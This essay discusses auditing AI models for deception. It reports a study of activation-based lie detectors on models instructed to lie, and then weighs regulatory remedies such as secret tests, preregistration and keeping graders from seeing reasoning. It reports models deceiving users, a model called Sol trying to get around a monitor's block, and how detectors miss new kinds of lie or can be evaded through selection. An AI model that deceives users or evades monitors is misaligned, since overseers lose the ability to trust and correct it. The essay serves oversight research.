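*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* measures how much an auditor gains from seeing activations. The researchers trained small neural networks to detect lies by four open-weight models that had been told to deceive users about simple facts. They varied how much of each model the detector could see, the number of example conversations (100 to 3,000) and the detector's size.

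Detectors given only the text of the replies had AUROCs ranging from 0.78 on a Mistral model to 0.91 on a Gemma model. Access to the hidden layer nearest the model's output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer and 100 conversations, detectors averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers. With that layer and 3,000 conversations, they reached 0.98.

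This suggests that a developer could give auditors most of the benefit without giving them access to the whole model, which might ease its worries about trade secrets. But the experiment probably exaggerates the advantage over text. For text, the detectors received only a rough summary of the word counts in each reply, and a capable language model could learn more from the same replies.

Detectors did much worse on kinds of lie missing from the training data. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model picks a wrong answer after a user states a harmful purpose, detectors were close to chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). With more training data, detectors usually did slightly worse on new kinds of lie, and deeper access did not reliably help.

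The figure for new lies matters more for a release decision. Suppose these figures applied to whole models, the scores of honest and deceptive models followed bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flagged 10% of honest models. Passing the test once would then lower the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 0.3% at an AUROC of 0.99, but only to about 8.4% at an AUROC of 0.67.

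### Which remedies would help

A regulator could keep a detector secret until the developer has finished training. OpenAI built some of Astra's behavioural tests after training had ended. In one test, after a second model had blocked an unsafe action, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. But a secret test loses some of its value once the developer learns the result and retrains the model, so the regulator would need to limit the number of attempts or have different kinds of detector ready.

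Secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI has published datasets and code for measuring monitorability so that other researchers can build on its tests and other developers can report comparable results, though some of the tests rely on private data. A regulator could similarly publish practice questions and the scoring method but keep the real test questions secret.

Outside auditors would remove the developer's control over scoring only if they could run their own tests. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An auditor assessing a release would need activations from the exact version the developer planned to release and records of any earlier attempts.

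Preregistration would prevent a developer from choosing the rules after seeing the results. Before the test, the developer would publish the detector, the questions, the threshold, the number of runs and what would happen if the model failed. It would then report every attempt. This would close the gap between 4.4% and 98.8% in the retry example, but it wouldn't make a poor detector more accurate.

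The fixed rules should include how to measure success. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI renamed one of its measures of how models reason about oversight and removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion. It disclosed these changes, and they may have made the card clearer. But in a release test, a regulator would also need the result on the original measure.

A ban on training against the test is harder to enforce. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that automated graders, which score a model's work during training, should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders can see it, training may reward reasoning that only looks innocent.

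Accidents can still happen, as they did at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's assessment of the consequences.

A ban on using the detector in training may not be enough, even if the developer obeys it. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure from graders shaped Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and the company was still investigating why. Discarding every model that fails the test also selects for models that evade the detector, even if the detector never affects training.

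The regulator could check the detector on the finished model by training copies of the model to conceal harmless secrets, questioning the copies and counting how many of their lies the detector catches. If it misses most of them, she should disregard a pass by the original model. If it catches most of them, that would be encouraging, but the detector could still miss a lie that the model had learned in some other way.
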